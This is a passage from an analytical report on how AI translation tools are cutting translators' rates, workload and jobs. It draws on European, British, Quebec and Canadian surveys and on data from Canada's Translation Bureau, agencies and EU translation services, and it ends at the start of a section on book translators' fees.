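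But competitors, agencies and clients can use the same tools. Once everyone is twice as fast, buyers compare prices again, and more cuts may follow the first 30%. Asano, who uses AI for research and for comparing possible wordings, distinguishes working more efficiently from selling the time saved at a low price. The objection is strongest for routine text that many people can translate equally well. A translator with scarce knowledge, such as of pump engineering, may be able to keep more of the gain.

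*年轻译员的窄路* (叮叮猫, 2026), based on interviews with four translators in China, describes repeated cuts of this kind. Agencies had lowered rates since 2024 by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time, begun to deduct repeated characters, and switched many jobs to checking AI drafts, which paid less but took almost as much work. At the low end of the market, offers of 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters had become common. The article contrasts today's usual 150 to 200 yuan with 350 to 500 in earlier years, but the older figure was for high-end work, so the true fall was probably smaller. One of the four still accepted only jobs that paid at least 250 yuan, and could turn down lower offers because translation was a sideline to a job in the pharmaceutical industry.

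The post-editing discount predates ChatGPT. In a 2020 study that Girletti and Lefer cite, 50 experienced post-editors at a Spanish company already considered their rates too low for the effort. In 2024, Belgian agencies paid freelancers an average of about 60% of their translation rate for post-editing, in line with Lommel's estimate for 2023. Lommel's estimate is of what clients pay, but the two figures give no sign that the discount had grown much by 2024. The more visible change since ChatGPT's release is that agencies apply the discount to more of the work.

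## Workload and income reported by freelance translators

A freelancer can lose income even if no client cuts her rate, because clients can send less work. If a translator who charges €0.10 a word goes from 500,000 words a year to 350,000, her revenue drops 30%, from €50,000 to €35,000. Her income drops by a larger percentage, because her software, insurance and association fees stay the same. If those come to €8,000 a year, her income before tax drops 36%, from €42,000 to €27,000.

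Official statistics record the number of translators but not how much they translate, so most evidence on workload comes from surveys of freelancers. The annual European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) is the longest-running of these. A federation of translation companies started it in 2013, and associations of freelancers, a network of universities and the European Commission now help run it.

### How the European survey works

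ELIS Research runs its survey online each winter. Freelancers, agencies, language departments, university staff and students fill in separate questionnaires that share core questions about how business went last year and what they expect next. Anyone in the field can take part. The European Commission's Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation, in *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025), invited language professionals to respond by 31 January. Answers are anonymous, so nobody can track individual translators from one year to the next.

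Most results on workload are net balances, like the price results in the previous section. A translator who lost one small client counts the same as one who lost nearly all their work, so the balance shows the direction of change in the market but not its size.

In the 2025 edition, ELIS Research mostly used a finer scale, from −2 for a strong decrease to +2 for a strong increase. Freelancers' activity in 2024 averaged −0.31. This average doesn't show how many freelancers reported a strong decrease or how many reported an increase. It would be the same if 31 in every 100 reported a decrease and the rest no change, or if 20 reported a strong decrease, 20 a decrease, 31 no change and 29 an increase.

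Agencies also estimated the percentage change in their revenue, which helps convert scores on the scale into money. Half reported lower revenue, by 19% on average, and 18% reported higher revenue, by 16% on average. If the rest saw no change and every agency counts equally, the average loss is 6.6%, which corresponds to the agencies' score of −0.40. At the same ratio, the freelancers' score of −0.31 would correspond to a loss of about 5%.

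This is only a rough guide, and an average loss of 5% can hide large individual losses. For example, if every freelancer has five clients who bring in equal revenue, and one freelancer in four loses a client while the others' revenue stays the same, the average loss is 5%, but the freelancers who lost a client have each lost a fifth of their revenue.

ELIS Research also warns that the answers partly reflect "the general mood of the market". In the 2025 edition, freelancers said that both their own activity and the global market had declined in 2024. Their answers about their own activity are more reliable, because freelancers can tell from their invoices whether they earned less but have to guess how the whole market did, partly from what colleagues say.

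### Four editions of falling expectations

The decline began with a market that fell short of freelancers' expectations. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2023* (2023), 636 freelancers reported on 2022. A net 27% thought the market had grown, more than 20 points below what freelancers had expected a year earlier. Human translation had suffered more than any other service, while post-editing and other work based on machine translation had grown. Language models can have had very little to do with these results, because almost all of 2022 came before ChatGPT.

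In the same edition, respondents mainly saw artificial intelligence as a threat, whereas a year earlier they had mainly seen it as an opportunity. ELIS Research thought that press coverage of ChatGPT might explain the change. This explanation is likely, since translators had had only weeks to lose work to ChatGPT itself. Freelancers' written comments had also become more negative, mostly about pay, but ELIS Research noted that most of its own figures didn't support them.

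A year later, the figures matched the earlier comments. According to the 2024 edition from ELIS Research, freelancers reported a decline in both activity and prices for 2023, the first time they had done so. The report states that a majority of them reported this but, as with prices, that may only mean that more freelancers reported falls than rises. Some of the causes were unrelated to language models. Results were poor in countries with weak economies, and the 2023 Hollywood strike hurt audiovisual work.

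| Edition | Freelancers | Last year's result | Expectation for the new year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 636 | Market growth: net +27% | Lower than a year earlier |
| 2024 | 919 | Own activity: first reported decline | Own activity: net +12% |
| 2025 | 654 | Own activity: −0.31 on the scale from −2 to +2 | Own activity: net +2% |

The results column mixes three measures, so it can't show whether 2024 was worse than 2023. The expectations are easier to interpret, and all three years fell short of them. After a disappointing 2022, freelancers lowered their hopes for 2023 and were disappointed again. They then hoped for modest growth in 2024 but saw a clear decline. People who wanted to exaggerate their troubles would probably not have kept making forecasts that were too optimistic.

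The 2026 edition, published in March, covers 2025, which does not seem to have brought a recovery. Bowker and Rodrigues, researchers at Université Laval in Quebec, compare the edition with their own survey in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026) and list it among the European reports of a falling volume of work. They note one exception in it, an increase in business from entertainment, arts and culture.

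### Why confidence fell faster than income

In the 2025 edition, the share of freelancers who earned enough from freelancing had declined only slightly, but the share who saw it as a viable long-term option had dropped below half. In all, 53% questioned their future as freelancers, and 23%, or about 150 people, were considering giving up freelance work.

One explanation is that translators can lose income and still earn "enough". A translator whose income falls from €45,000 to €38,000 may still be able to pay her rent, and so will still say she earns enough. But she has lost 16% of her income and can see that two more such years might leave her short. Some of the 68% who said they earned enough in 2022 probably had a comfortable margin that they have since lost.

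Another explanation is that people who stop earning enough also stop answering surveys. For example, 68 of 100 freelancers might earn enough at first. If 8 of those 68 then fall below the line and 12 of the other 32 leave the profession, 60 of the remaining 88 earn enough. The share is still about 68%, although 8 fewer people make a living from translation.

The make-up of the sample gives this some support. Full-time freelancers rose from 70% of respondents in the 2024 edition to 77% in 2025. If translators were mostly reacting to lost work by taking a second job and freelancing on the side, the part-time share should have gone up. It may have gone down because people with a new main job no longer think a survey of translators is meant for them, or because part-timers were harder to reach that winter for some unrelated reason.

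Confidence fell among freelancers at every level of seniority, and most among the newest, who had still been confident a year earlier. This could mean that starting out in the profession has become harder, but few of the survey's respondents are under 30, so the result for newcomers is based on a small group.

In their comments, freelancers attributed their doubts to less work, pressure on prices, especially from large agencies, and the replacement of translation by post-editing, which is cheaper and less valued. They also expected competition to increase, even though they thought the number of translators in their country would fall slightly. Both can happen if work disappears faster than translators leave the profession.

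### Surveys of association members

People who answer an open invitation, as in ELIS, may be unusual, so a survey with a high response rate is a useful check. In November 2025, 290 of the 505 members of Mediterranean Editors and Translators (57%) responded to the association's survey (MET, 2025). Of the freelancers who responded, 62% said their main income had dropped in the past two years.

If freelancers answered the survey at the same rate as other members, the share of all MET's freelancers who had lost income was between about 36% and 78%. The lower figure assumes that none of the freelancers who did not respond had lost income, and the higher figure assumes that all of them had.

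MET's question also covers two years, so it can detect a slow decline better than a question about one year. But many members combine translation with other work, and 71% of respondents also edit. A fall in main income could therefore come partly from editing, which language models can also do.

In Britain, a team from four universities surveyed 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026). Respondents reported moderately high satisfaction with their work overall but were much less happy with their pay. Only a quarter felt that they earned a fair amount for their experience. Thirty wrote that they were considering leaving the profession, most often citing too little work and low rates.

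Post-editing also made up less of these translators' work than the industry's figures might suggest. Bowker and Rodrigues, citing the published study, report an average of 23.5%. For almost two-thirds of the translators it was less than a quarter of their work, and for nearly a fifth it was more than half. The average therefore describes few of them well, since some have largely become post-editors while most have changed much less. Those who did more post-editing tended to consider their pay less fair.

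Translators were also dissatisfied with their workload before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' association SFT, also cited by Bowker and Rodrigues, 38% were unhappy with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work. Some of the complaints made in 2025 are the same, and only asking translators to compare their income over time can show what has changed.

### Quebec

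Surveys from outside Europe are scarcer. In November and December 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey. Of these, 307 answered the questions about how AI had affected their relations with clients. They commonly reported losing work and having clients who insisted on the use of AI tools. Most of those who answered a later question felt that their work was moving from translation to post-editing.

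Canada's two official languages create a steady need for French versions of English documents, and more than 80% of respondents worked in that direction. The law may not protect Quebec's translators from automation, however, because English and French are among the languages that machines translate best. Respondents, who could choose several fields, most often named general translation, which is probably easier to automate than patent translation.

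The results are weaker evidence than MET's about how many translators have lost work. The 307 respondents were 11% of the membership, and 175 people completed the full questionnaire, which the researchers expected to take 45 minutes. Translators worried about AI have more reason than others to spend that long on it, but those who had already moved to another job would have had little reason to start. Of those who described their employment, 53% were freelancers and over a third worked for agencies, so the reports of lost work don't all concern freelance income.

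### How the work disappears

Clients rarely tell translators that they have been replaced. If an agency that used to contact a freelancer every week now does so once a month, she may not know whether it has switched to machine output, found someone cheaper or lost its own client. This probably explains why some of the Quebec translators were unsure whether AI had cost them work. They were even less sure whether any clients had come back after a bad experience with AI. Buyers may be returning, as Nimdzi reports, even if few individual translators have noticed.

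Laura Radosh, a freelance translator, saw requests fall from about four a month to one. A client also offered her 60 cents a line, when the lowest offer she had seen before was 80 cents. If a translator gets a quarter of her former requests and does each job for 25% less, her income from those clients falls to 19% of what it was, a larger loss than either rates or job counts would show alone.

Radosh's offer also shows why published rates can lag behind the market. A freelancer who turns down 60 cents and waits for a better job still reports her rate as 80 cents, so her lost income appears in the surveys as less work.

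Translators with other income can wait longer for work when requests stop coming. About a third of European freelancers already needed other work to supplement their income in 2022. The Chinese translator described in the previous section could refuse low offers because their main income came from a job in the pharmaceutical industry. Translators without such an income may have to accept low offers, which lowers prices for everyone else. If they take a second job instead, they are less available for short-notice requests, and agencies may stop calling them.

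### Freelancers with steady or rising income

MET's younger members reported better results than its freelancers in general, and 63% of those under 40 were earning at least as much as two years earlier. The German association BDÜ also says in its *Newsletter Oktober 2025* (2025) that quite a few colleagues, particularly younger ones, want to use the upheaval for a fresh start.

Translators usually earn little at first and more once they have regular clients, which could explain the MET result more simply than young translators adapting better. Someone who started in 2022 and earns the same in 2025 as in 2023 has missed the growth that an older colleague had at that stage. MET also groups "the same" income with "more", although the same income buys less after inflation. Only 26% of the younger members felt optimistic about their careers, so many who had not lost income were still uneasy, much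 like the freelancers in ELIS.

Elsewhere, the differences depend on the type of work. The 2025 edition of ELIS cites market research in which companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual services were thriving, while the downturn hit small agencies and freelancers in written translation hardest. The increase in entertainment and culture in the 2026 edition is consistent with this. But such work can't absorb all translators. Fewer than 30% of the Quebec respondents specialised in entertainment, arts or culture, and a translator who has spent twenty years on insurance documents would be competing with people who already have clients in those fields.

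In the British survey, translators based in the UK and those working into English were the least motivated to stay in the profession. Machines translate well into English, and foreign companies can often judge an English text for themselves. Where translators live may matter for other reasons, such as living costs, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to language.

### Who answers and who has left

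The freelancers in these surveys are mostly established professionals. In ELIS 2023, more than 70% had worked in the industry for over ten years. In Quebec, almost half of respondents had at least 21 years of experience and only 2% had two years or less. Association members are also overrepresented, though their share of freelancers in ELIS fell from 77% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Established translators have had time to gain direct clients and build savings, so beginners may well be doing worse.

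The mix of countries in ELIS changes too. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the number of French freelancers rose from 80 (9% of the sample) to 152 (23%), while Italians fell from 140 to 59 and Britons from 79 to 37. If the French freelancers were much gloomier than the rest, the average would have worsened even if nobody's business had changed.

The larger share of French respondents in 2024 can't account for the whole decline, however. Suppose French freelancers scored −0.60 for activity that year and everyone else −0.22, which together give the reported −0.31. With the previous year's share of French respondents, the score would still have been negative, at −0.25. The mix of respondents does matter for small changes from year to year.

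Two other biases push survey results in opposite directions. Translators with a grievance are more likely to respond, and busy ones may not have time, which makes the market look worse than it is. Bowker and Rodrigues suspect that freelancers are especially keen to answer because AI threatens them more. But surveys also miss translators who have left the profession, which makes the market look better than it is. If a fifth of translators quit and the total amount of work also fell by a fifth, those who stayed could truthfully report an unchanged year.

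MET's figures are the best guide to which bias is larger because they leave the least room for bias from nonresponse. Even if no member who skipped the survey lost income, at least a third of MET's freelancers did. The bias from people leaving the profession remains, because the 505 exclude anyone who gave up translation and let their membership lapse.

A question about the past year can also miss earlier losses. A translator who lost 30% of her work in 2023 and has had steady orders since would report no change for 2024 or 2025. A net balance that returned to zero would therefore mean that work had stopped falling, but she would still have 30% less than in 2022. BDÜ avoided part of this problem in summer 2025 by asking more than 1,250 participants about changes over the previous three years, starting just before ChatGPT's release.

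## Agencies and in-house translation departments

When clients order less translation, freelancers, agency owners and salaried staff lose money at different speeds. A hypothetical agency with revenue of €1 million a year might pay freelancers €620,000, spend €300,000 on its own staff, software and rent, and leave its owner a profit of €80,000. If clients cut their orders by 19%, revenue drops to €810,000. Payments to freelancers automatically fall by the same 19%, or €117,800. The owner loses the other €72,200, which is 90% of the profit. The project managers lose nothing at first, but if the owner dismisses one who costs €45,000 a year, the owner recovers more than half of the lost profit.

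Freelancers together lose the most money in this example, but there may be forty of them, and most will have other clients. The owner loses a larger share of income than most freelancers do, and one employee loses a whole salary a few months later. These proportions are realistic for a small European agency after a bad year. In the 2025 survey by ELIS Research, revenue had fallen at half of the 179 agencies, by an average of 19%, and the average gross margin on translation was 38%.

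### Staff cuts at small and medium-sized agencies

Most of the agencies in the survey are family businesses, and 88% had revenue below €5 million. Of all the agencies, 39% (roughly 70) reported fewer staff in 2024 and 11% (roughly 20) reported more. These figures do not show how large the cuts were. Overall, the agencies did not expect to rehire in 2025.

Revenue and staffing both fell on balance in all eleven countries with enough answers to meet the survey's threshold for reliability. Belgian agencies reported the steepest fall in revenue of the eleven, at −0.80 on the scale from −2 to +2. Spanish agencies reported fewer staff despite almost stable revenue (−0.06) and rising profitability. This suggests that some agencies cut staff because they could do the same work with fewer people, though only sixteen Spanish agencies took part.

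Asked why activity had declined, 77% of agencies blamed structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology and changes in how clients buy translation. Another 14% expected business to return to normal, and 9% blamed outside factors such as the economy. Agencies can't always know the cause, because a carmaker that sends fewer manuals doesn't have to say whether it is in financial trouble or has started using a chatbot. Even a mistaken belief about the cause can affect staffing, since an agency has a good reason to keep its experienced project managers through a bad year only if it expects orders to return.

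Some agencies have probably closed. In the survey, 81 respondents had seen the number of language companies in their market fall, and 13 had seen it rise. The company records that Volkova compiled show a 1% increase between 2022 and 2024, so agencies may overestimate the closures. However, a company can stop taking orders long before it leaves the register.

Retirement will also account for some closures, since the median respondent was 55 and 18% were over 60. These owners may get less for their companies than they had hoped, because buyers are paying much lower multiples of earnings, according to Nimdzi. For example, if a company's profit fell from €80,000 to €50,000 and the multiple fell from five to three, its price would drop from €400,000 to €150,000. Unlike freelancers, who have no business to sell, owners may have counted on this money as a pension.

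ELIS Research's 2026 edition, as quoted by CIOL, describes companies moving from pure production to a wider range of language services, with some much further along than others.

### What stable gross margins show

Agencies also reported lower profitability in 2024, while freelancers reported lower prices. Yet the agencies' gross margins stayed stable, at 38% for translation and 24% for interpreting. ELIS Research notes that the margins do not confirm the drop in profitability, but the two results are compatible because an agency pays its own costs out of its gross margin. The agency in the example had a gross margin of 38% before and after its bad year, although its profit almost disappeared.

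Because their margins have stayed stable, small agencies have probably passed on to clients most of the savings from software that makes translation cheaper. They kept their percentage but lost income, as did their freelancers. Suppose a client used to pay €100 for a job, of which the freelancer got €62 and the agency €38. If the client now pays €80 and the agency keeps its 38%, the freelancer gets €49.60 and the agency €30.40. The client saves €20, of which €12.40 comes from the freelancer and €7.60 from the agency. If the agency had kept charging €100 while paying the freelancer €49.60, its margin would have risen to just over 50%, but the survey shows no such rise.

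This may not hold for large agencies, which hardly took part in the survey and are the ones freelancers complain about most. The average margin can also stay stable while what agencies sell changes. For example, an agency that earns half its revenue from human translation at a 26% margin, and half from machine output at a 50% margin, would still report 38% overall. If all its spending on the machine output goes to software suppliers, freelancers get only 37% of its revenue, compared with 62% at an agency that sells only human translation at the same overall margin.

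The survey also misses agencies that closed after their margins collapsed. Nimdzi, whose research includes much larger companies, describes intense pressure on margins and says clients sometimes expect AI to cut prices by up to 75%. If an agency kept a 38% margin, a 75% cut would reduce the freelancer's pay for a job from €62 to €15.50. She would have to finish the job in a quarter of the time to earn the same hourly rate.

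### The largest companies

Nimdzi's ranking shows how differently companies of different sizes did in 2025.

| Companies | Change in revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 largest | +3.6% |
| 20 largest | +3.4% |
| 100 largest | +1.1% |
| Ranks 51 to 100 | −4.3% |
| Outside the top 100 | −1.1% |

The ten largest companies earn about half of the top 100's revenue. The top 100 grew by only 1.1%, so the other ninety must have shrunk by roughly 1.4% overall. The main divide therefore seems to be between the ten or twenty largest companies and everyone else. Companies ranked 51 to 100 did worse than those outside the top 100. Nimdzi partly attributes this to cuts in government spending, which hurt medium-sized companies that depended on public contracts.

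Some of the largest companies' growth also came from acquisitions, which raise a company's revenue even if clients order no more translation. XTM International, which grew by 60% in 2025, acquired three technology companies that year. ELIS Research cites an earlier Slator index in which the larger companies' revenue was flat without acquisitions, while more of the small specialised agencies lost revenue. A weaker dollar also inflated the 2025 growth of European companies, because Nimdzi converts their revenue into dollars.

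Revenue grew much faster in the newest Slator index than in Nimdzi's ranking. LocReport's summary, *The 2026 Slator Index*, reports that total revenue rose 8.2%, to $10.3 billion, and that a few very large agencies accounted for more than half of the market's growth. Mergers may explain much of the gap between the two rankings, and so may differences in which companies they include. According to LocReport, revenue fell at 22.9% of all firms and at 57% of smaller firms. Both figures can be right only if smaller firms make up no more than about 40% of the list.

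Growth at a large language services company does not necessarily mean more work for translators. LocReport's *TransPerfect Posts 7% Growth in 2025 as Language Services Fall Below 50%* (2026) reports that TransPerfect, an American company and one of the largest in the industry, increased its revenue by 7% in 2025, to $1.32 billion. Traditional language services made up less than half of that revenue for the first time, so their revenue must have grown by less than 7% and may have fallen. All of the company's other units grew, including legal services, call centres and media production, according to Slator's *TransPerfect 2025 Financial Results*. TransPerfect also reported strong demand for its translation-related services, and its co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, rejected the idea that the fall below half was bad news for the industry.

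Nimdzi found that some companies had cut their in-house linguists and project managers by 20% to 25%, while staffing across the industry fell by less than 5% in 2025. It also claims that automation has tripled productivity, but that gain probably applies only to a few steps, such as preparing files and assigning jobs, or to a few companies. If it applied to most tasks, companies with falling orders could manage with a third of their staff.

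Less detail is available on Britain, where ATC describes "a period of forced and accelerated transformation" after a couple of difficult years. Its research from early 2026 divides agencies into "Innovators" and "Followers" in their use of AI, and finds merits in both approaches. Nimdzi is more pessimistic about small agencies, because they can't afford to build their own AI systems. Small agencies are also less enthusiastic about language technology than larger ones. In ELIS, 47% of agencies with revenue under €1 million mentioned it as a negative trend and 22% as a positive one, while both figures were 29% among larger agencies. But a small agency can rent good translation software cheaply, so its lack of capital may matter less than its lack of large clients.

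### Canada's Translation Bureau

Salaried translators in public bodies have more protection than agency staff, and Canada shows in detail what happens to them when demand keeps falling. The federal Translation Bureau, founded in 1934, serves Parliament and government departments. Departments pay for its services and can hire private suppliers instead, as Bohbot explains in *The Canadian Translation Bureau*. When departments order less, the Bureau loses revenue, much as an agency would.

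The Bureau plans to cut 339 employees between 2025 and 2030, almost a quarter of its workforce. It intends to do this by not replacing people who retire or resign, though Bowker and Rodrigues call it a layoff. According to the business plan quoted in The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), the Bureau wants to remain financially viable despite "an overall drop" in demand for traditional translation, as departments turn to free internet tools or buy their own AI tools.

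These reasons can be checked against the Translation Bureau's yearly figures. The table combines its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* and *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Both fiscal years end on 31 March. Amounts are in Canadian dollars and exclude services to Parliament, which have a separate budget. "Other spending" is total expenditure minus payroll.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
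|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,269 | 1,172 | −8% |
| Translators | 730 | 683 | −6% |
| Administrative and other staff | 435 | 383 | −12% |
| Words translated by professionals | 325 million | 253 million | −22% |
| Revenue | $166.7 million | $141.6 million | −15% |
| Payroll | $118.5 million | $111.2 million | −6% |
| Other spending | $44.6 million | $35.1 million | −21% |

The Bureau went from a surplus of $3.6 million to a deficit of $4.7 million in one year, so its concern about viability is genuine. It lost 97 employees that year, compared with the 68 a year that an even pace over five years would have meant. Some of the drop in words translated came from Parliament, where an election slowed work, but the volume for departments also fell, by 20%.

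Departments had alternatives to the Bureau. For *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) obtained an internal presentation from December 2024 in which the Bureau reported that departments' demand had fallen 17% in 2023–24, although they were producing more content. The Justice Department had built its own tool, JUSTranslate, and ran more than 57 million words through it in the first year. The department acknowledged that the Bureau would otherwise have translated some of those words.

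The Bureau then developed its own tool, GCtranslate, and launched it in June 2025, partly to stop public servants from pasting sensitive documents into free websites. A year later, the government announced its release across the public service (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). By the end of June 2026, the tool had translated about 380 million words, about 50% more than the Bureau's professionals had translated in the latest fiscal year.

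Most of the words GCtranslate translates would probably never have gone to translators. Departments sent the Bureau about 53 million fewer words in 2025–26 than the year before. Even if GCtranslate had translated all of them, they would make up only about a seventh of the tool's total. About 30% of its translations are from French into English, compared with 7% of the professionals' work for departments, which suggests that many English-speaking public servants use it to read French messages they would once have skipped or asked a colleague about.

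AI may not explain the whole decline. The federal government is cutting the entire public service by 10% by 2029 while spending $1 billion on adopting AI (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*), and a smaller public service may order fewer translations. But the Bureau plans a cut more than twice as deep, and demand had dropped sharply well before 2025.

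### The dispute over the cuts

The translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), objected as soon as it learned of the plan. In *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), CAPE predicted that translators would have to work faster and that quality would fall. French speakers would suffer most, since the Bureau translates mainly from English into French. The union doesn't oppose AI itself. According to Dill's *Canadian government to pilot AI translation tool in six departments* (2025), CAPE president Nathan Prier wants translators to use AI in their work and to have a say in how the government introduces it.

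Mario Morneau, a spokesperson for the responsible department, told The Canadian Press that the reduction would also affect administrative and management positions and that the final number could change with demand. The Bureau would keep enough staff for high-quality translation and use private suppliers when needed. Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, said AI could be useful but a qualified professional had to be involved.

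The union's concern about quality has some support. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports numerous errors by GCtranslate in its first six months, before the government-wide release, though the tool may have improved since. The union's hope that clients will come back has less support. Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the translators' unit at CAPE, told Reevely and Hemmadi in 2025 that clients usually returned to human translators within months, after finding serious mistakes. But the volume for departments fell by a fifth in the year that had just begun when he spoke, so any clients who returned were too few to make up for those who left.

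The conflict continues. On 20 October 2026, the day before collective bargaining was due to begin, leaders of three public service unions and opposition members of Parliament jointly condemned the cuts in Ottawa, as Rebei (2026) reported in *« Le français en paye le prix »*.

Cutting jobs through attrition protects the Bureau's current translators from dismissal, but the people who would have replaced them are not hired. The Bureau's student translators fell from 69 in 2024–25 to 36 a year later.

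### European institutions and company departments

The Translation Centre that serves the European Union's agencies had a similar fall. It produced 491,728 pages in 2024, 19% fewer than in 2023, according to Paperjam (2025), a Luxembourg business magazine. Yet in a survey, 77% of its translators called their workload unsustainable. One said that machine translation had arrived too fast and that staff still had to check everything for invented content.

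Translators can have more work even when their department translates fewer pages, if management expects time savings that don't materialise. Suppose a translator who used to finish five pages a day now has a target of eight with machine drafts. If each page still takes 70% as long as before, eight pages take as long as 5.6 used to, or 12% more than a full day. The department's total output can still fall if it has fewer translators or gives them other tasks. Hersberger made the same complaint about Canada, where public servants can have a person review a machine translation, which adds to the translators' work.

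International institutions have reported fewer cuts than other employers. In the 2025 ELIS, their language departments reported no significant reductions in size and a larger increase in workload than national or private departments did. This group includes the European Commission's translation service. But few international institutions took part that year, so the evidence for their relative stability is limited.

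Of the 71 language departments in the survey, 32% reported fewer staff and 10% reported more, and their budgets fell on balance. Among agencies, 39% reported fewer staff, but with so few departments the difference could easily be chance, so in-house staff were not clearly safer than agency staff. Departments of all types expected further cuts to staff and budgets in 2025, although most thought the language industry as a whole would grow.

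In the same survey, the average size of a language department fell from 128 people to 82, with a drop of almost half in national public agencies and an even larger one in private companies. This is probably no cause for alarm, because the median stayed at 18, and it would have fallen too if most departments had shrunk by a third. For 71 departments, the difference between the two averages amounts to about 3,300 people, and two or three very large departments that didn't answer in 2025 could account for it.

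Private companies are the least documented employers of translators. They rarely publish the size of their language departments, and a manufacturer that does not replace its two translators when they leave has no reason to announce it.

### Do employers cut outsourcing first?

Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that a company with both salaried and freelance translators may cut its outsourcing first. This is plausible because an employer can stop sending work to a freelancer immediately, but has to give an employee notice and often severance pay. Salaries are also a fixed cost, so when salaried translators don't have enough work, every job sent to a freelancer is an extra expense.

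The Translation Bureau told members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that 60 staff interpreters worked alongside 70 private suppliers, who allowed it to handle peak periods and adjust in quieter times. Hersberger said in 2025 that staff had more work despite falling demand because the Bureau was outsourcing less translation to freelancers.

The Bureau's accounts support this. Payroll fell by 6% in 2025–26, while other spending, which includes payments to contractors and items such as software, fell by 21%. If $15 million of that other spending was for costs that didn't change, payments to contractors fell by about a third.

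The word counts also suggest that when an employer protects its own staff, a moderate fall in demand becomes a steep one for its freelancers. Suppose freelancers had translated 100 million of the 325 million words in 2024–25, leaving 225 million for the staff. At the same pace, the remaining staff translators would have translated about 210 million words in 2025–26, leaving just over 42 million of that year's 253 million for freelancers, a drop of more than half. The starting share is invented, but the general point does not depend on it.

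European and American evidence is less direct. In Europe, language departments in private companies expected to outsource less in 2025. In the United States, self-employed people accounted for nearly all of the interpreting and translation jobs lost between 2023 and 2025. But freelancers can stop working for many reasons other than reduced outsourcing, and neither source follows individual employers' decisions over time.

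Some European Union agencies, however, have turned from the Translation Centre, with its salaried translators, to cheaper freelancers. Low freelance rates make this more tempting. An employer that pays a translator €60,000 a year, including social contributions, for 500,000 words spends €0.12 per word. If a freelancer will do the same work for €0.09, the employer can save money by outsourcing more, provided it can reduce its payroll. Translation agencies that employ few translators have little outsourcing to protect them with. Their salaried staff are mostly project managers, whose work also shrinks when orders fall.

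Who loses work first depends on the employer, but permanent staff in public bodies seem to be the best protected, because their employers can often shrink by waiting for people to retire. Employees of small agencies have a regular salary but work for businesses that can lose most of their profit in a year. Freelancers have no job security with any single client, but they can spread the risk across several. A freelancer with ten equal clients loses a tenth of her revenue when one leaves, whereas an employee who is dismissed loses her whole salary. Spreading the risk helps less when several clients start using the same software at the same time.

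### New roles for salaried translators

Bowker and Rodrigues also raise the possibility that in-house translators can move into new roles when their employer introduces AI. Their example is data curation, which means selecting and cleaning the texts used to train or guide translation software. A translator who has spent years on pump manuals knows which old translations are reliable and which terms have changed, which a software engineer would not know. Freelancers may know just as much, but they have no employer to offer them the new role.

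CIOL's list of possible roles includes terminology work, managing language projects, advising on cultural differences, and language governance, which means deciding which texts an organisation may leave to a machine and who has to check the others. Nimdzi reports strong demand for computational linguists and for people who write and test instructions for language models. It also finds that experienced specialists who audit AI output can charge more. The European Commission's *International Translation Day* (2026) presents the diverse language roles in the Commission's translation service, which is also working on a language model for the EU institutions.

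None of these sources gives the number of people in such roles. The closest figures are staff numbers from the Translation Bureau, which built an AI tool with the help of its language professionals and so should have needed some of them in new positions. It had 31 terminologists in both March 2025 and March 2026. They handled about half as many terminology requests, and new entries in the government's terminology database fell from over 4,900 to nearly 2,700. The category that includes administrative, procurement and policy staff shrank by 52 people.

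Some translators may have moved to technical work without changing their job title, and others may have joined different departments. But the Bureau's total still fell by 97 posts, so it cut more posts than any it created for AI specialists. Its chief executive, Jean-François Lymburner, is more hopeful. He told Bohbot that the Bureau could offer several levels of service, from very fast translation to complex documents with one or more reviews, and that its role could only expand in a world where AI generates language. The Bureau's role could expand in that sense while it employs fewer people.

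Small departments have even less room for new positions. A department of 18 people, the median in the European survey, might need one person to maintain its glossaries and test new software. If its translation work fell by a quarter, that job would make up for only a small part of the loss. Agencies also offer few such jobs, since only 11% of the language companies Nimdzi surveyed reported a strong focus on technology.

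Even as orders fell, 27.6% of companies in Nimdzi's research reported a shortage of linguists, and 18% reported a shortage of technical staff. Nimdzi worries that experienced translators are leaving because they find post-editing tedious, and that too few people will remain who can reliably check AI output. Companies may therefore have too few senior reviewers in some languages and too little work for other translators. A translator with the right language and subject could benefit from the shortage, but many companies would hire them to check machine translations, the same work that led others to leave.

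## Books, subtitles and games

People choose novels, series and games for pleasure and may give up on one if the dialogue sounds stilted. Publishers and studios therefore have a commercial reason to pay for good style, which matters much less in a pump manual. But few people compare a translated novel with the original, so readers notice clumsy sentences more easily than mistranslations. Viewers of a subtitled film hear the original and may catch mistakes if they know some of the language.

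A literary translation has a copyright separate from that of the original book. The translator grants the publisher the right to use the translation, usually for a fee per page and sometimes a share of later sales. For picture books, publishers often pay a flat fee. Subtitlers usually charge by the minute of film, and game translators mostly by the word.

### What book translators earn

*Honorarumfrage Buch 2023/24*, a survey by Germany's association of literary translators, VdÜ, covers 1,417 book contracts from 2021 to 2023. Publishers paid an average of €19.27 for a standard page of at most 30 lines of 60 characters. An earlier survey, Fock and Schickenberg's *Literaturübersetzende in Deutschland* (2012), found that literary translators averaged about 1,100 pages a year, which would bring in about €21,200 at that rate. Losing one 300-page novel would cost such a translator €5,781, or 27%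 of a year's fees.

Fees had stagnated long before ChatGPT. Publishers paid an average of €17.68 a page for translations from English, according to VdÜ's *Honorarumfrage Buch 2016*, and €17.85 in the 2021–23 contracts. Across all languages, the average fee rose by 2.9% between the last two surveys while consumer prices rose by 16.7%, a loss of about 12% in real terms.

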